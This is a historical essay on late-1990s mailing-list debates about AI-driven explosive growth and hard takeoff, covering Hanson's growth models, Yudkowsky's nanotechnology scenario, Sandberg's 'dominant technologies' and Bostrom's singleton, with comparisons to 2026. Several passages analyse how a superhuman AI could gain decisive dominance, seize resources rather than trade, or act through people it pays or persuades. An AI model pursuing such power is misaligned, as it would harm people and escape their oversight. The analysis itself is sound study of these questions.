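Hanson's fullest account of what fast growth requires, *Is a singularity just around the corner?* (June 1998), treated growth as a matter of supply and demand. An economy grows by using part of its capital to make more capital, and he counted skills as capital along with machines and buildings. Technology determines which investment projects are available and how well they pay, while human nature determines how much return people want before they will put off consuming.

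The supply side gives the economy two modes. In the slow mode, people will invest much more for a slightly higher return, so better technology mainly raises the share of capital that they invest. Hanson estimated that this share rose from 7 to 34 percent between 1750 and 1995, while the market rate of return rose only from 3 to 5 percent. In the fast mode, the share is already close to its maximum, so better technology raises the growth rate instead.

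His equations show the change of mode clearly. In them, s is the share invested and A is the total yearly return on the worst project that people still fund. With his figures for 1995, investors supply capital according to A = 1.6 percent ÷ (0.5 − s), and the economy grows at s × A.

| Share invested | Return on the worst project | Growth of the economy |
|---|---|---|
| 34 percent (1995) | 10 percent | 3.4 percent a year |
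| 45 percent | 32 percent | 14 percent a year |
| 49 percent | 160 percent | 78 percent a year |

Hanson looked at the worst project rather than the best or the average because competition uses up most of the extra return on better projects. Nobody owns the long-term right to enter a new market, so firms rush in as soon as it promises an ordinary return. Microsoft's dominance of operating systems gave it very attractive investments in 1998, but the prospect of those investments had made all the competitors for that position try harder. A technology that makes a moderate number of projects far more profitable may therefore not change the growth rate. To speed up the whole economy, it has to improve even the projects that were barely worth funding.

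Bottlenecks make it harder for a single technology to speed up the whole economy. Most production needs many different inputs, so making one of them nearly free barely lowers the cost of the final product. If electricity cost almost nothing to generate, consumers would still pay for delivery, which accounted for most of the price. Computers were getting cheaper very fast, but the cost of training people who understood both computers and the business that used them was not falling as quickly. Hanson concluded that a single new technology was unlikely to push the economy quickly into the fast mode, though all new technologies together might do so in a century and a half.

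The evidence for that date is weak. Hanson estimated that investment had risen 13 percent of the way to its ceiling by 1750, 34 percent by 1825, 50 percent by 1905 and 68 percent by 1995. He extrapolated the trend and reached 100 percent near 2150. The growth figure for 1750 came from two countries, and he called it very crude. He also assumed, "somewhat arbitrarily", that investors receive half of the return on their projects.

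The argument about breadth does not depend on the date, and it is a good reason to doubt that nanotechnology or faster chips alone would transform growth. It is much weaker against machines that can do almost any job, because almost every project employs people. Hanson concluded that a persuasive case for a future technology should explain, in standard economic terms, why it would meet his conditions, and three months later he made such a case himself.

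### Faster processors and Moore's law

On 7 September Hanson took Vinge to be claiming that progress speeds up when the processors behind it speed up. He replied that progress had accelerated greatly over the hundred thousand years up to about a century ago, although human brains had not become any faster. Over the last century, he said, computers had become enormously faster but progress had hardly accelerated.

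Hal Finney replied that evening that many things affect progress, so it could have accelerated in the past for other reasons, and powerful computers might still make a difference. He suspected that a threshold explained the last century, since all the world's computers together still had little power compared with all its brains. On current trends, they would have more within a few decades. If that power grew to millions or billions of times humanity's, and programs used it as well as people use theirs, the ability to solve problems might grow by a similar factor.

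Finney also doubted that growth rates would properly measure the change. Laboratories might produce ideas far faster than society could absorb them, so that some people would race ahead while others held back, which he called "social shear". Hanson replied that there had always been more ideas than anyone could implement. He added that even if computing power was what mattered, its then-current pace of growth implied an economy that doubled about every two years, and he was not sure this was fast enough to be Vinge's scenario.

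An economy that doubles every two years grows by 41 percent a year, roughly nine times as fast as the world economy grew then. So on the second day of the symposium, Hanson was already discussing a transformation of the economy and questioning only whether it was dramatic enough. Finney had raised the idea on the list in October 1996, when he asked whether growth could rise to the pace of computer performance if the economy became more closely tied to computers. Finney's threshold was also a good answer to Hanson. In Hanson's own later model, computers also barely affect growth while they do few jobs.

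*Staring into the Singularity*, an essay on Yudkowsky's web pages, gave a more definite scenario. In it, computers reach human equivalence around 2035, when human engineers need two years to double computer speeds. Computers then take over the engineering. Their first doubling takes two years, but they now think twice as fast, so the next takes one year and the one after that six months. The endless series adds up to four years, at which point computing power becomes infinite.

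On 18 September Hanson called this the closest thing to a coherent argument for explosive growth that he had seen. It assumes that the time needed to double computer speeds shrinks in proportion to the thinking that goes into it. Hanson objected that if all human thought counts, the assumption doesn't explain why hardware did not improve at all for ages while the population grew, or why doubling times had not changed to match the tripling of the population since 1930. If only hardware research counts, he said, doubling times had still not shortened in proportion to the number of researchers, though he had no figures and asked the list for some. He did not expect that doubling the number of researchers next year would halve the doubling time, or that putting lots of people to work on computers in 1700 would have helped much.

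Later experience supports Hanson on the number of researchers. In a study of long-run growth, the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy noted that keeping up with Moore's law was getting more expensive. But in Yudkowsky's scenario the engineers become faster rather than more numerous, and speed helps even with steps that must be done in sequence, as long as the engineers don't have to wait for a factory to make the chips. Hanson's figures are therefore weaker evidence against the scenario than he supposed, and the wait for the factory may be a stronger objection.

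Damien Sullivan disputed the scenario's premise that progress so far had come from "constant, unenhanced minds". He pointed out that engineers already used computers to lay out and simulate chips, so each generation of chips helped design a faster one. He accepted that computers might eventually contribute the ideas as well, but he didn't see why the result would be "explosive, as opposed to exponential".

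Sullivan had noticed that a milder form of Yudkowsky's feedback already existed between computers and their design, and that it had produced only steady doubling. But engineers still did an essential part of the work at human speed, which might have kept the doubling steady. Once machines did that part too, the past pace would be a less reliable guide to future growth.

Yudkowsky answered within hours that the scenario was meant to illustrate positive feedback and was not a technical argument. He agreed that it was not plausible as it stood, because nobody could justify extending the doubling indefinitely or assuming that AIs would have exactly human abilities. But he also called it pessimistic, a "least-case argument", because it left out nanotechnology, quantum computing and any improvement in the quality of thought. Hanson replied that if Yudkowsky wanted people to accept it as a lower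 bound, he had to defend it against the criticisms.

Hanson was right about this, because a lower bound, unlike an illustration, cannot rest on assumptions that nobody believes, and leaving out some sources of speed does not make up for exaggerating another. Hanson then asked whether anyone except Yudkowsky thought Yudkowsky's first post on the subject was a persuasive technical analysis. Yudkowsky explained that the post was a selection from a summary, and that posting the full speculation would bring the mailing list "to its knees".

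### A jump in the rate or a jump in the level

When Yudkowsky still accepted examples from the past, he described human prehistory as long periods of stability broken by sudden leaps. Hanson agreed that there might have been breakthroughs, but said they were short only compared with a million years, and that they raised the rate of growth rather than suddenly increasing the amount of anything. He pointed out that the number of Cro-Magnons did not rise a hundredfold in a few years. He thought the past suggested that growth would speed up again, but came nowhere near supporting "AI gods in a few weeks".

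Yudkowsky replied that he was talking about smartness, which evolution had raised sharply, not population. He added that one can always miss the big changes by looking at too short a period, since there had been no large evolutionary change since the Cro-Magnons, no large social change since agriculture and cities, and no large change in computing since the transistor. His reply about smartness is reasonable, but the evidence for a sharp rise comes from bones and tools, which cannot show whether the rise took a century or ten thousand years, let alone support a claim about a takeoff in weeks.

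Hanson's distinction between a jump in the growth rate and a jump in the level matters a great deal when the new rate is moderate. An economy that doubles every fifteen years takes a century to grow a hundredfold. If it suddenly starts to double every eighteen months, it is still the same size on the first day, and people have ten years before it is a hundred times larger. But if it starts to double every two weeks, it grows a hundredfold in about thirteen weeks, and for anyone living through that, a jump in the rate is hardly different from a jump in the level.

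Hanson took the last case seriously. In *Long-Run Growth Trends* (Hanson, 1998), a post of 5 June, he had already told the list that the economy might switch within about fifty years to a doubling time of between one month and four years. He developed the idea in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson, 1998), which he was still revising in 2000. He combined the economic historian Brad De Long's estimates of world output with newer figures for prehistoric population. He then looked for the simplest series of exponential curves that would fit two million years of data, and found that three were enough.

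| Period of growth | Time for world output to double | Date it became dominant | Speed-up over the period before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | About 150 times (over the growth of animal brains) |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC | About 250 times |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 | About 145 times |

If a fourth period brought a similar speed-up, output would double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. Hanson thought the economy might well reach such a period within a century. The best single, continually accelerating curve fit the data much less closely than separate periods did, and it reached infinity in 2004. Similarly, when Billy Brown wrote of steadily accelerating progress, Hanson replied on 15 December 1998 that economic trends showed no acceleration over the previous half century and that patents, if anything, showed a slowdown.

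Hanson's forecast depends on only two changes of growth rate in human history, or three if one includes the evolution of animal brains, and he had no theory of what caused them. For the earliest period he relied on a handful of population estimates derived largely from genetics. His preferred model did badly when he tested it on data that ended in 1900. It predicted that output would rise 22-fold over the next century, but output rose 37-fold. It also placed the industrial transition around 2060, forty years later than it did when fitted to the full data.

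In March 2000 Finney questioned the 6.3-year doubling time, since the economy was taking about fifteen years to double. Hanson replied that the industrial transition was only half finished and that the growth rate would keep rising. It has not risen since then. World output has grown by three to four percent a year and takes about twenty years to double. People still disagree about the pattern of long-run growth. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* treats Hanson's paper as the main attempt to examine whether an even faster period might follow, but leaves open whether modern growth came from continuous acceleration or from a new kind of growth.

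### Hanson's own explosion

On 27 September, John Clark tried to make Hanson's case for him, and suggested that change was slowing down. Hanson replied that he had never said the Singularity would not happen, only that its supporters had not made clear what it was or offered a coherent argument for it. He thought the long-run growth trend was the strongest argument, and gave it "substantial credence", though it left a lot of uncertainty. He thought a theory of what would cause the next change would add a lot more confidence.

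Hanson suggested one in the same post. He said growth was limited by how fast the number of workers could rise, and that uploads or AIs would remove that limit. The next day Max Rasmussen objected that workers' ability to learn mattered more than their number. Hanson agreed that smarter workers now contributed more to growth than larger populations did. But he was looking for something that could change the growth rate, and he said machines might make the number of workers grow much faster, while nobody knew how to make people learn much faster.

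By 30 September he had a model. In *Economic Growth Assuming Machine Intelligence* (Hanson, 1998), he announced that growth rates could easily rise tenfold or more. The working is in the paper itself. Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, begins with a standard formula for output:

Y = A × L^α × K^β × M^γ

Here L is labour, M is ordinary computers, K is all other capital and A is the general level of technology. The exponents measure how much output responds to each input. Hanson changed the standard formula by counting machines that can replace human workers as labour and giving them the same price as computers, which halves every two years.

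He set the exponents at 0.25 for labour, 0.5 for other capital and 0.02 for computers. He also assumed that population grows by 1.5 percent a year and general technology improves by 1 percent. A price that halves every two years falls at a continuous rate of 34.7 percent a year. Before machines can replace workers, output grows at

(1 + 0.25 × 1.5 + 0.02 × 34.7) ÷ (1 − 0.5 − 0.02) = 4.3 percent a year.

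Once they can, the exponent for labour joins the one for computers, and output grows at

(1 + 0.27 × 34.7) ÷ (1 − 0.5 − 0.27) = 45 percent a year.

The economy then doubles in eighteen months instead of sixteen years. The numerator rises fivefold because the supply of labour now depends on the price of computers instead of the birth rate. The denominator falls by about half because the economy can now produce workers and reinvest in them, as it does with machinery.

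Hanson's explosion is in the number of machines doing ordinary jobs. It doesn't require any machine to become smarter than a person or to redesign itself. The machines' wages fall as fast as computer prices, possibly below what a human needs to live, though people who own a share of the capital could become very rich.

The result is more sensitive to some assumptions than to others. If only people still do some jobs, such as personal service that customers want from a human, and these jobs keep a fifth of labour's original exponent, the doubling time is 27 months. But if all the exponents are a fifth larger, it falls below six months.

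Hanson also tried a version in which technology improves with experience. If machines take over slightly less than 4 percent of labour's part in production, the economy's doubling time falls from sixteen years to thirteen months. At 4 percent, steady growth becomes impossible and the economy accelerates without limit. Computers have probably taken over more than that share of office work since 1998 without this effect, so this version is too sensitive to be a good forecast. Doug Bailey asked whether a model of this general kind would suit AI better, and on 5 October Hanson explained that he had avoided one partly so that nobody could accuse him of rigging the result.

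This caution left out the process Yudkowsky cared about, because in Hanson's main model computers get cheaper at a fixed pace, however many machines work on improving them. If the machines made prices halve every year, output would grow by 86 percent a year and double in ten months, and the doubling time would be shorter if prices fell faster. The model can therefore show that machine workers are enough for very fast growth, but not how fast the machines would improve.

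Yudkowsky called the outcome a "Weak Singularity" and considered it improbable. He wrote on 1 October that if it did happen, it would probably end in the violent death of a significant fraction of mankind, because such rapid change would shatter national economies and make it tempting to strike first. Hanson asked how that was an objection to his analysis, which concerned growth, wages and population. It did not contradict the analysis, although a large war would change all three.

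Hanson forecast a period of faster growth three months before the symposium, so he had not abandoned a belief in slow growth under pressure from Yudkowsky. In late September he added a cause for the faster growth. Two years later, in *The Next Really Big Enourmous Thing* (Hanson, 2000), he told the list that he had given economists at George Mason University a talk on how cheap robots could produce a "singularity".

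On 10 October 2004 Finney forwarded an essay in which Hanson predicted that the economy might double every week or two, probably because of uploads. Finney asked how this fitted with the June paper's conclusion that a single technology was unlikely to push the economy quickly into very high growth.

The essay contains most of an answer. Hanson wrote that the world spends only a small part of its income on land and energy but about 70 percent on human labour, so a cheap replacement for labour could have a huge effect. Such a replacement would have the breadth that the June paper's argument required. In 1998 computers made some tasks cheaper, but people still had to do the rest, so their labour stayed scarce and expensive. A machine that could do nearly everything would remove that scarcity.

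The two papers are harder to reconcile on timing. In June 1998 Hanson thought the world took a long time to absorb even a technology as broadly useful as the computer. In the 2004 essay he pictured growth of 6 percent in 2040, 8 percent in 2042, 14 percent in 2043, 50 percent in 2044 and 500 percent in 2046. Machine workers would presumably speed up the absorption by helping to install more machine workers, but they would still need factories, power and permission.

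### Growth theory since

Hanson's model was unusual in 1998, but its central idea is now standard in the economics of AI. *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth?*, from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), defines "explosive" growth as world output growing by more than 30 percent a year. Standard growth models typically predict this if they assume that capital can replace labour very effectively. More capital then produces more output, which can be invested in more capital, and a shortage of workers no longer slows the process.

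That describes machines that multiply, but economists also study machines that help with invention. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion, Jones and Jones distinguish the use of AI in producing goods from its use in creating ideas. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, revised in September 2025, draw a similar line between AI that lets capital replicate itself and AI that lets capital improve itself. They find that both processes generally raise growth, and that the literature suggests sufficiently advanced AI would probably enable both. Hanson's main model covered replication, while Yudkowsky cared about improvement. Growth theorists model improvement with equations much like the ones the two men argued over, and the results depend on how quickly new ideas become harder to find.

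So current theory supports the Hanson of late September better than the Hanson of June. It gives little support to a takeoff in hours or weeks, because growth of 30 or 45 percent a year would transform the world over a decade. But it doesn't rule one out, since growth figures may lag far behind what machines can do. Output in 2026 still grows at an ordinary pace, as Hanson's model predicts for a period when machines do a small share of all jobs. That pace does count against the date he took from the historical trend, since his median forecast had the economy starting to double every one or two years around 2025.

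Growth depends heavily on the jobs that machines cannot do. In Hanson's formula, extra machine work can always partly make up for a shortage of human work, which is why the economy still grows by 31 percent a year when people keep a fifth of labour's role. If every hour of machine work instead needed a fixed amount of human work, output could grow no faster than the human work, however many machines there were. People would then limit growth in the same way that power lines do in the June paper.

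## Could one machine outrun everyone else and change the world within weeks?

Even a vastly superhuman machine would have to act on a world full of people, factories and possible rivals. Several people in the 1998 discussion accepted, at least for the sake of argument, that such a machine could exist, but doubted that it would change everything suddenly. Benford and More thought its dependence on everybody else would slow it down. Sandberg asked whether its owners could stay ahead long enough to matter.

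### A surge or a singularity

More found it doubtful that human-level AI would soon become superhuman, and even more doubtful that the world would then change within weeks. He wrote that the second idea comes more easily to a computer scientist than to an economist. To change anything, a superintelligence would need plenty of money and the cooperation of people, companies and other machines. It would have to work mostly at the pace of large organisations, which would be slower than the superintelligence but would still run most of the economy.

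His evidence was the history of the computer. Businesses had used computers for decades, but he saw gains in productivity only in the previous few years, after companies had redesigned their work around the machines. He expected "a Surge, not a Singularity", in which progress would speed up more than people were used to but never become close to vertical.

The computer is a good example of a tool whose full benefits come only after people reorganise. Unlike the computers of the 1980s, a superintelligence could plan the reorganisation itself, but it would still need managers, unions and regulators to agree. More also thought that one superintelligence, or a few, would make little difference to overall growth. But a program can be copied, so the number of superintelligences would depend on how many computers their owners could get. His estimate makes more sense for the route he considered most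 likely, a closer integration of people with machines, because people would have to adopt it one by one.

He allowed that advances requiring only thought might meet less resistance. Mathematics has since been a good example. Proofs require no factory or customers, and mathematics is one of the fields that AI has changed fastest.

Benford's "resistive term" was a broader version of the same objection. He expected a small part of humanity to take off and then run into glitches, power failures and the anger of everybody else, since "envy is eternal". He also said that most people would barely notice the departure, which is hard to reconcile with their anger. His better point was that physical power would still depend on dealing with the people left behind, who would, for example, supply the electricity a machine runs on.

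A resistive term in an equation grows with a process and holds it back. In Moravec's runaway equation, knowledge that starts at 1 and grows at a rate equal to its own square becomes infinite at t = 1. If we subtract a hundredth of its cube from that rate, knowledge levels off at 100 instead. It still reaches 50 at about t = 1.03, compared with t = 0.98 without the resistance. So Benford was right that a small resistance can prevent an infinity, but it doesn't necessarily prevent a very fast rise to a high level.

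Vinge replied to Benford that some barriers that look immovable may be misconceptions, and that superhumans would soon have their own infrastructure and depend little on those who stayed behind. He told Sandberg that an era of "throw-away" infrastructure was coming, in which new systems would be so much better and so easy to install that even people with huge investments in old ones would have to switch. Mobile phones are a fair example, since many countries adopted them without ever finishing a landline network. But mobile networks still took years to build, and Vinge did not explain how long "soon" was.

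Yudkowsky attributed the objection to the profession of the people who made it. On 18 September he posted a humorous history of the debate in the style of the King James Bible. In it, science fiction authors who have watched the government ruin the space program conclude that a lack of infrastructure will defeat the superintelligent. Their disappointment with the space program does not make them wrong about infrastructure.

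Finney described a more worrying kind of friction, "social shear", in which some people race ahead while others hold back. He warned that shear strain often resolves catastrophically. If he was right, resistance might lead to a sudden jump instead of More's smooth surge, because unused inventions could pile up for years until somebody found a way round the resistance and used many of them at once.

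### Drexler's word for it

Yudkowsky's argument relied on nanotechnology to remove the delay. An assembler that took a day to copy itself would become about a trillion assemblers in forty days, and these could then build whatever the AI had designed. In his reply to More, Yudkowsky called such technology "rapid infrastructure". Until the AI could create it, the AI would mostly be limited to the computers it already had. In the longer essay, he listed solving the protein folding problem among the advances that would give the AI more computers.

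He did not think people had to invent nanotechnology first. On 18 September he wrote that humanity already had the resources for a Singularity, even without progress in any field but his own. Given computing power equal to a human brain's and an effort on the scale of the Manhattan Project, he thought he could have an AI with superhuman scientific ability within five years. The AI would then need between an hour and a year to do the rest.

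For this to work, the AI would have to design the first assembler largely by thinking, and somebody or something would have to build it with existing equipment. The day before, Yudkowsky had named that equipment as either a standard machine for turning DNA into protein or a scanning tunnelling microscope, which can move single atoms. One such microscope was already accessible over the Internet.

This was the weakest part of the argument. Yudkowsky wrote that he could not visualise nanotechnology and took Drexler's word that it would allow very high computing power. He was "given to understand" that solving a set of research problems would be enough to make the first replicator. If Drexler worried that nobody could program such fast computers, Yudkowsky was ready to reassure him. Each specialist would vouch for his own part, but Yudkowsky knew of nobody who understood all the parts well enough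 to project the whole curve. He based the interval of an hour to a year on what he called his "amateur's grasp" of the subject.

In *Professional intuitions*, Yudkowsky (1998) wrote that the best way to learn what nanotechnology could do was to ask Drexler or go to work for Zyvex, a company that hoped to build assemblers, and not to extrapolate from the rise of agriculture. Hanson replied a week later that asking Drexler had obvious problems with bias, and that it was better to evaluate Drexler's arguments. He also repeated that any argument for a rate of change has to take time into account. Hanson was right, because even if Drexler was correct about which arrangements of atoms are possible, that would not tell anyone whether a brilliant designer needs a week or thirty years to make the first one.

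Yudkowsky still expected change to come quickly. In August 1999, another list member quoted him as expecting virtually everything Drexler had ever written about to arrive within a year of the first assembler.

In 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 largely solved one of the research problems, predicting a protein's shape from its sequence, but six years later nobody has built a general assembler. This is only moderate evidence against Yudkowsky, because AlphaFold predicts shapes and does not plan laboratories, and a superhuman engineer might find a route that people have missed. Still, it suggests that solving a problem on a computer can leave a lot of slow laboratory work to do.

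Without nanotechnology, machine intelligence could still rise rapidly, but much of the sudden change in the physical world would not happen. Bostrom accepted that a superintelligence would then presumably not turn the Earth into a giant computer in a few days, but he still expected very quick changes, partly in thoughts and experiences. A machine could also act through people, by paying or persuading them, and through any equipment connected to a network.

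Friction also slows destruction less than it slows construction, since a city that took decades to build can burn in a day. More's examples all concern building things or running companies, so they do not cover destruction.

On 5 January 1999, Yudkowsky called nanotechnology a "wild card" whose first uses would be entirely destructive. He feared that well-meaning researchers would publish their results and that somebody would then reduce the Earth to "grey goo", a mass of replicators that had consumed everything else. In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (1999) therefore set 2010 as the target date for a seed AI, and preferred 2005, to finish before nanotechnology could wipe out humanity. According to *Is rushing friendly AI our best hope of preventing grey goo*, he forecast in 1999 that a nanotechnological catastrophe would come between 2003 and 2015, and put the chance of human extinction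 from the technology at 70 percent or more.

So his argument depended on nanotechnology being easy for a superhuman AI, and he also expected ordinary people to develop it within a few years. He was wrong about people, which is a reason to trust his claim about AI less, because both came from the same second-hand view of how hard the problem was. His error doesn't settle whether the technology is possible. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) still lists nanotechnology, along with bioweapons and drone swarms, among the destructive technologies that rapid AI progress might bring.

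### Sandberg's dominant technologies

Sandberg reasoned that if technology accumulates faster than knowledge of it spreads, the gap between the leaders and everyone else grows, and at the extreme one small group might dominate the world. He therefore wanted to compare the speed of invention with the speed of diffusion.

He thought new technologies were spreading faster. Few people use a new technology at first, then the number rises steeply, and it levels off when most people have it. In the examples he looked at, newer technologies went through these stages faster than older ones. Swedes still called the mobile phone the "yuppie's teddy bear", although a sizeable share of them now owned one.

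Trade would help too, because even a group that is better at everything gains from it. Suppose that in a day an AI can produce either 1,000 chip designs or 100 tonnes of steel, and a human town can produce either one design or 10 tonnes. To make a tonne of steel, the AI has to give up ten designs, while the town gives up only a tenth of one. If they trade one design for one tonne, both gain. Sandberg added that people who sell knowledge have a reason to teach their customers, because customers become better partners as they learn.

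This is a good argument for expecting trade between groups that respect each other's property. It doesn't show how the gains would be divided, and a sufficiently powerful AI might prefer to take the town's steelworks rather than trade with the town.

Sandberg asked how large a group has to be to keep developing indefinitely on its own. As knowledge grows, each project needs specialists in more fields, so a small group finds it very hard to get far ahead in all of them, and hiring the specialists would mean it was no longer small. He guessed that the minimum was between the population of a small nation and the entire world economy.

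Hanson had reached much the same conclusion on 8 September, when he wrote that growth is social. He thought that people today were vastly more intelligent than their ancestors of a hundred thousand years ago, if intelligence means what they know and can do, but that much of this intelligence lay in social organisation. An "isolated" seed AI would have to do without that organisation or replace it.

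A program that had learned every field could copy itself and assign one field to each copy, so a large enough computer might do the thinking of Sandberg's small nation. The nation's mines, power stations and chip factories are harder to replace, which is why people arguing about this keep returning to nanotechnology.

In 1999, Yudkowsky did not believe that a small group could even build the seed AI. He wrote in *The Plan to Singularity* that a true mind was too complex for any one project with a realistic level of funding. He wanted volunteers to develop the basic design in public and an industry to grow up around it. He dropped this plan after his own research organisation, the Singularity Institute, was created in July 2000. In a later note on the same page, he assigned the work to a private research team because he now thought that a seed AI might need fewer resources.

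Damien Sullivan complicated Sandberg's picture on 13 September by arguing that companies were already superhuman, since no single person fully understood a Boeing 747 or Microsoft Excel. He added that poorer countries could not easily make such products even when they understood them, because they lacked the reliable contracts and organisations needed to do so. A rival may therefore learn how a machine works long before it can build one.

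Sandberg defined a "dominant technology" as one that gives its first owner practically unlimited power over everybody else, and he set demanding conditions for it. Nothing must be able to stop the technology, not even simple measures such as hiding and infiltration. The owner must be able to detect attempts to develop something similar and be far enough ahead to prevent them. The owner must also be clearly willing to use the technology to dominate others, even if desperate groups might strike back irrationally.

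Nuclear weapons did not qualify, since the United States could not enforce worldwide control over their development. Sandberg thought that superintelligence and nanotechnology would probably not qualify either, because they would follow years of research, and competing groups and early prototypes would already exist.

The nuclear example is less reassuring than he made it seem. The United States had the only atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949. It lost that monopoly partly because it did not know how close the Soviet Union was to building one and partly because it was unwilling to attack. An atomic bomb doesn't help its owner find a rival's laboratory or design the next bomb. A superintelligence might be very good at both. Its owner might also be able to stop a rival without killing anyone, which would make a reluctant government more willing to act.

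### What a few weeks' lead is worth

The list took up this problem again in January 1999, when Billy Brown described how a nanotechnology project could turn a few weeks' lead into lasting dominance. In his scenario, engineers already have a library of designs when somebody builds the first assembler, and computers can do most of the engineering. The assembler's owner spends the first few days making factories, then makes supercomputers to speed up the design work and weapons to guard the borders. A second group with an assembler would follow the same growth curve but be too far behind to catch up.

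Brown did not consider this the most likely outcome, because automated engineering was progressing slowly. A few days later he added that the first owner would get a huge instant advantage only if designing such devices was easy but building the first assembler was very hard, so that a stock of unused designs was ready when it was built. He thought these assumptions contradicted each other, since nobody would have computers fast enough to produce the designs without already using a simpler form of nanotechnology.

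Sandberg replied on 9 January that somebody has to pay for the research and will want a return on it, so the first group would divide its resources between making money and continuing the research. A second group would soon follow, helped by knowing it was possible. He asked whether the board of 3M, a large manufacturing company, would decide to take over the world "in a literal and very military sense", and what would happen if an employee who disliked the plan leaked the assembler.

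Yudkowsky answered that he expected the inventors to publish and somebody else to try to monopolise the technology. Sandberg replied that it is hard to monopolise something that many people may already have downloaded. He was right, but Yudkowsky worried more that a technology that spread to everyone would also reach people willing to destroy a city with it. To address that danger, Sandberg proposed studying which weapons have which countermeasures, and he admitted that this work still needed to be done.

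The value of a lead depends on the speed of progress. If ability doubles every year, a group that is three months ahead is about 1.2 times as capable as its rival. If it doubles every month, the group is 8 times as capable, and if it doubles every week, about 8,000 times. So diffusion alone cannot rule out a hard takeoff. A rival three months behind stays close in ability only if progress is fairly slow, which is the point in dispute.

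Sandberg had a partial answer to this. If rapid progress soon reaches the physical limits of the technology, the leader stops there and the others catch up. Suppose ability doubles every week until it is about 1,000 times the starting level. The leader reaches the limit after ten weeks, and a rival who starts three months behind catches up in week 23. But for the three weeks before the rival starts, the leader has the full thousandfold advantage. Sandberg noted that the leader might use its time in front to secure a monopoly or an entrenched market position, in which case the rival would never catch up.

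### One power or several

In his symposium comment, Bostrom said that a world of several independent, competing agents would be partly predictable from economics, but he suspected there might not be several. On 8 September he defined a "singleton" as a power with no external competition, constrained only by physical nature and its own standards. His singleton thesis was that a permanent one would form in the not very distant future.

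The term "singleton" covers much more than a single machine that has seized control. Bostrom explained in November 1998 that a singleton could contain many independent minds and have almost any goal, including letting people pursue their own goals without coercion. It would avoid global waste, such as a race to colonise space that burned up resources. When McCluskey suggested the name "noncoercive world government" and remarked that the words sounded odd together, Bostrom gave the example of a society of uploads. The singleton could arrange their world so that they physically could not hurt or rob one another.

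The singleton thesis does not depend on a hard takeoff, because countries could in principle form a singleton by treaty over a century. A hard takeoff would be the quickest way to get one, and the most likely to produce one that nobody had agreed to. Bostrom gave the list a definition and a prediction, but little argument that the prediction was true. In late November he was still looking for a really good definition. Mitchell Porter's joke at the end of the symposium reflected how little evidence there was. He announced that he had discovered the secrets of the Singularity by flipping a coin, which had confirmed the singleton thesis.

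In Bostrom's later account, *What is a Singleton?*, the diffusion that Sandberg studied also protects people from bad government. Today, science and technology from other countries eventually reach a stagnant state, and those countries' success can inspire reform or revolution in a badly governed one. A bad singleton would have no other countries to learn from. Bostrom suggested that a good singleton might deliberately keep different societies within it to reduce this danger.

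Sandberg had treated rivals mainly as a check on the leader, but in Vinge's arms race between two states, close competition makes both sides hurry and take very large risks.

### Laboratories and offices in 2026

By late 2026 the leading companies had similarly capable models, and the best public ones from Anthropic and OpenAI were roughly tied on Epoch AI's index of benchmark scores. The best downloadable models were Chinese and were some months behind the leaders.

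A lead of that size gives a company little advantage at present. If the length of tasks AI can complete grows at the rate Tadepalli used, a company three months ahead can handle tasks about 1.6 times as long as its rivals can. This supports Sandberg's view that prior research and competing groups would keep the first owner from getting far ahead. However, the comparison covers only public models, and the leading companies have stronger unreleased ones.

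The gap could also grow now that AI is speeding up the research. If only one company speeds up, its lead grows every month. If they all speed up together, the leader stays the same number of months ahead, but each month brings more progress.

Sandberg was right that investors would want a return, and AI companies sell access to their best public models while they train the next ones. Yudkowsky's picture of naive researchers who publish everything fits less well, since companies now keep some of their findings private, as Anthropic did with much of METR's evidence.

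No AI company comes close to developing on its own, either. The companies' most advanced chips come from factories in Taiwan, which depend on machines from the Netherlands, and those machines need parts from many other countries. The smallest group that could develop such hardware by itself is still closer in size to the world economy than to a small nation. An AI that improved only its software could avoid this dependence for a time, if it had enough computing power for experiments.

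The economy as a whole has behaved much as More expected. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November 2026 that output per hour in nonfarm businesses had grown 2.1 percent over the previous year, at the low end of the range of growth rates for the past two years. At that rate, productivity takes about 33 years to double, while AI's abilities change noticeably within months.

Slow organisations are only one possible reason for the delay. Models still fell short of the standard Epoch expects of its staff, so part of the delay comes from what AI cannot yet do. The productivity figure doesn't show how much comes from this and how much from the time companies need to reorganise. If models became superhuman at everything, only the delay from reorganising would remain.

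Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, put more weight on reorganisation. They call AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, but they argue that human and organisational change will determine how quickly its effects arrive. They take the automation of AI research seriously without assuming that it will lead to superintelligence. Their position is close to More's, but they had the advantage of being able to watch organisations adopt AI that already exceeds people at some kinds of work.

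Their argument is strongest where an organisation has to choose to use a system, trust it and change its habits, and weaker where the developer is also the user. An AI company can put a new model to work on its own research as soon as the model is ready, without waiting for a hospital or a bank to change its procedures. National productivity grew at an ordinary rate while, by METR's estimate, the pace of progress at Anthropic doubled, so the national figure would give poor warning of a takeoff that began inside a laboratory.

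## What did the critics add between 1999 and 2001, on SL4 and on the Extropians list?

In September 2000 Eugene Leitl told the Extropians list that the first AI able to improve itself would leave every rival behind and wipe them all out. He was arguing against Yudkowsky's project. Leitl expected a hard takeoff, thought nobody knew how to make it safe, and wanted people to delay it. Other critics of these years also moved on from the question of speed, asking how a self-improving AI would come about, whether people could hold it back, and whether it would want to improve itself at all.

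### Where people could disagree

Before SL4, Yudkowsky had tried to set up a forum without this sort of argument. In *LIST: Singularitarians*, Yudkowsky (1999) announced a restricted mailing list for people who wanted to bring about the Singularity as fast as possible. He approved each member himself, and expected to relax his standards for interested millionaires. Members were to discuss specific projects and immediate choices. He excluded debate about the Singularity itself, and sent anyone who wanted it to the Extropians list. A member could post an article, another could respond, and the author could answer once. After that, they had to move to the Extropians list or write a counter-article of equal quality at least a week after the first article, so Hanson and Yudkowsky could not have had their three-week argument there.

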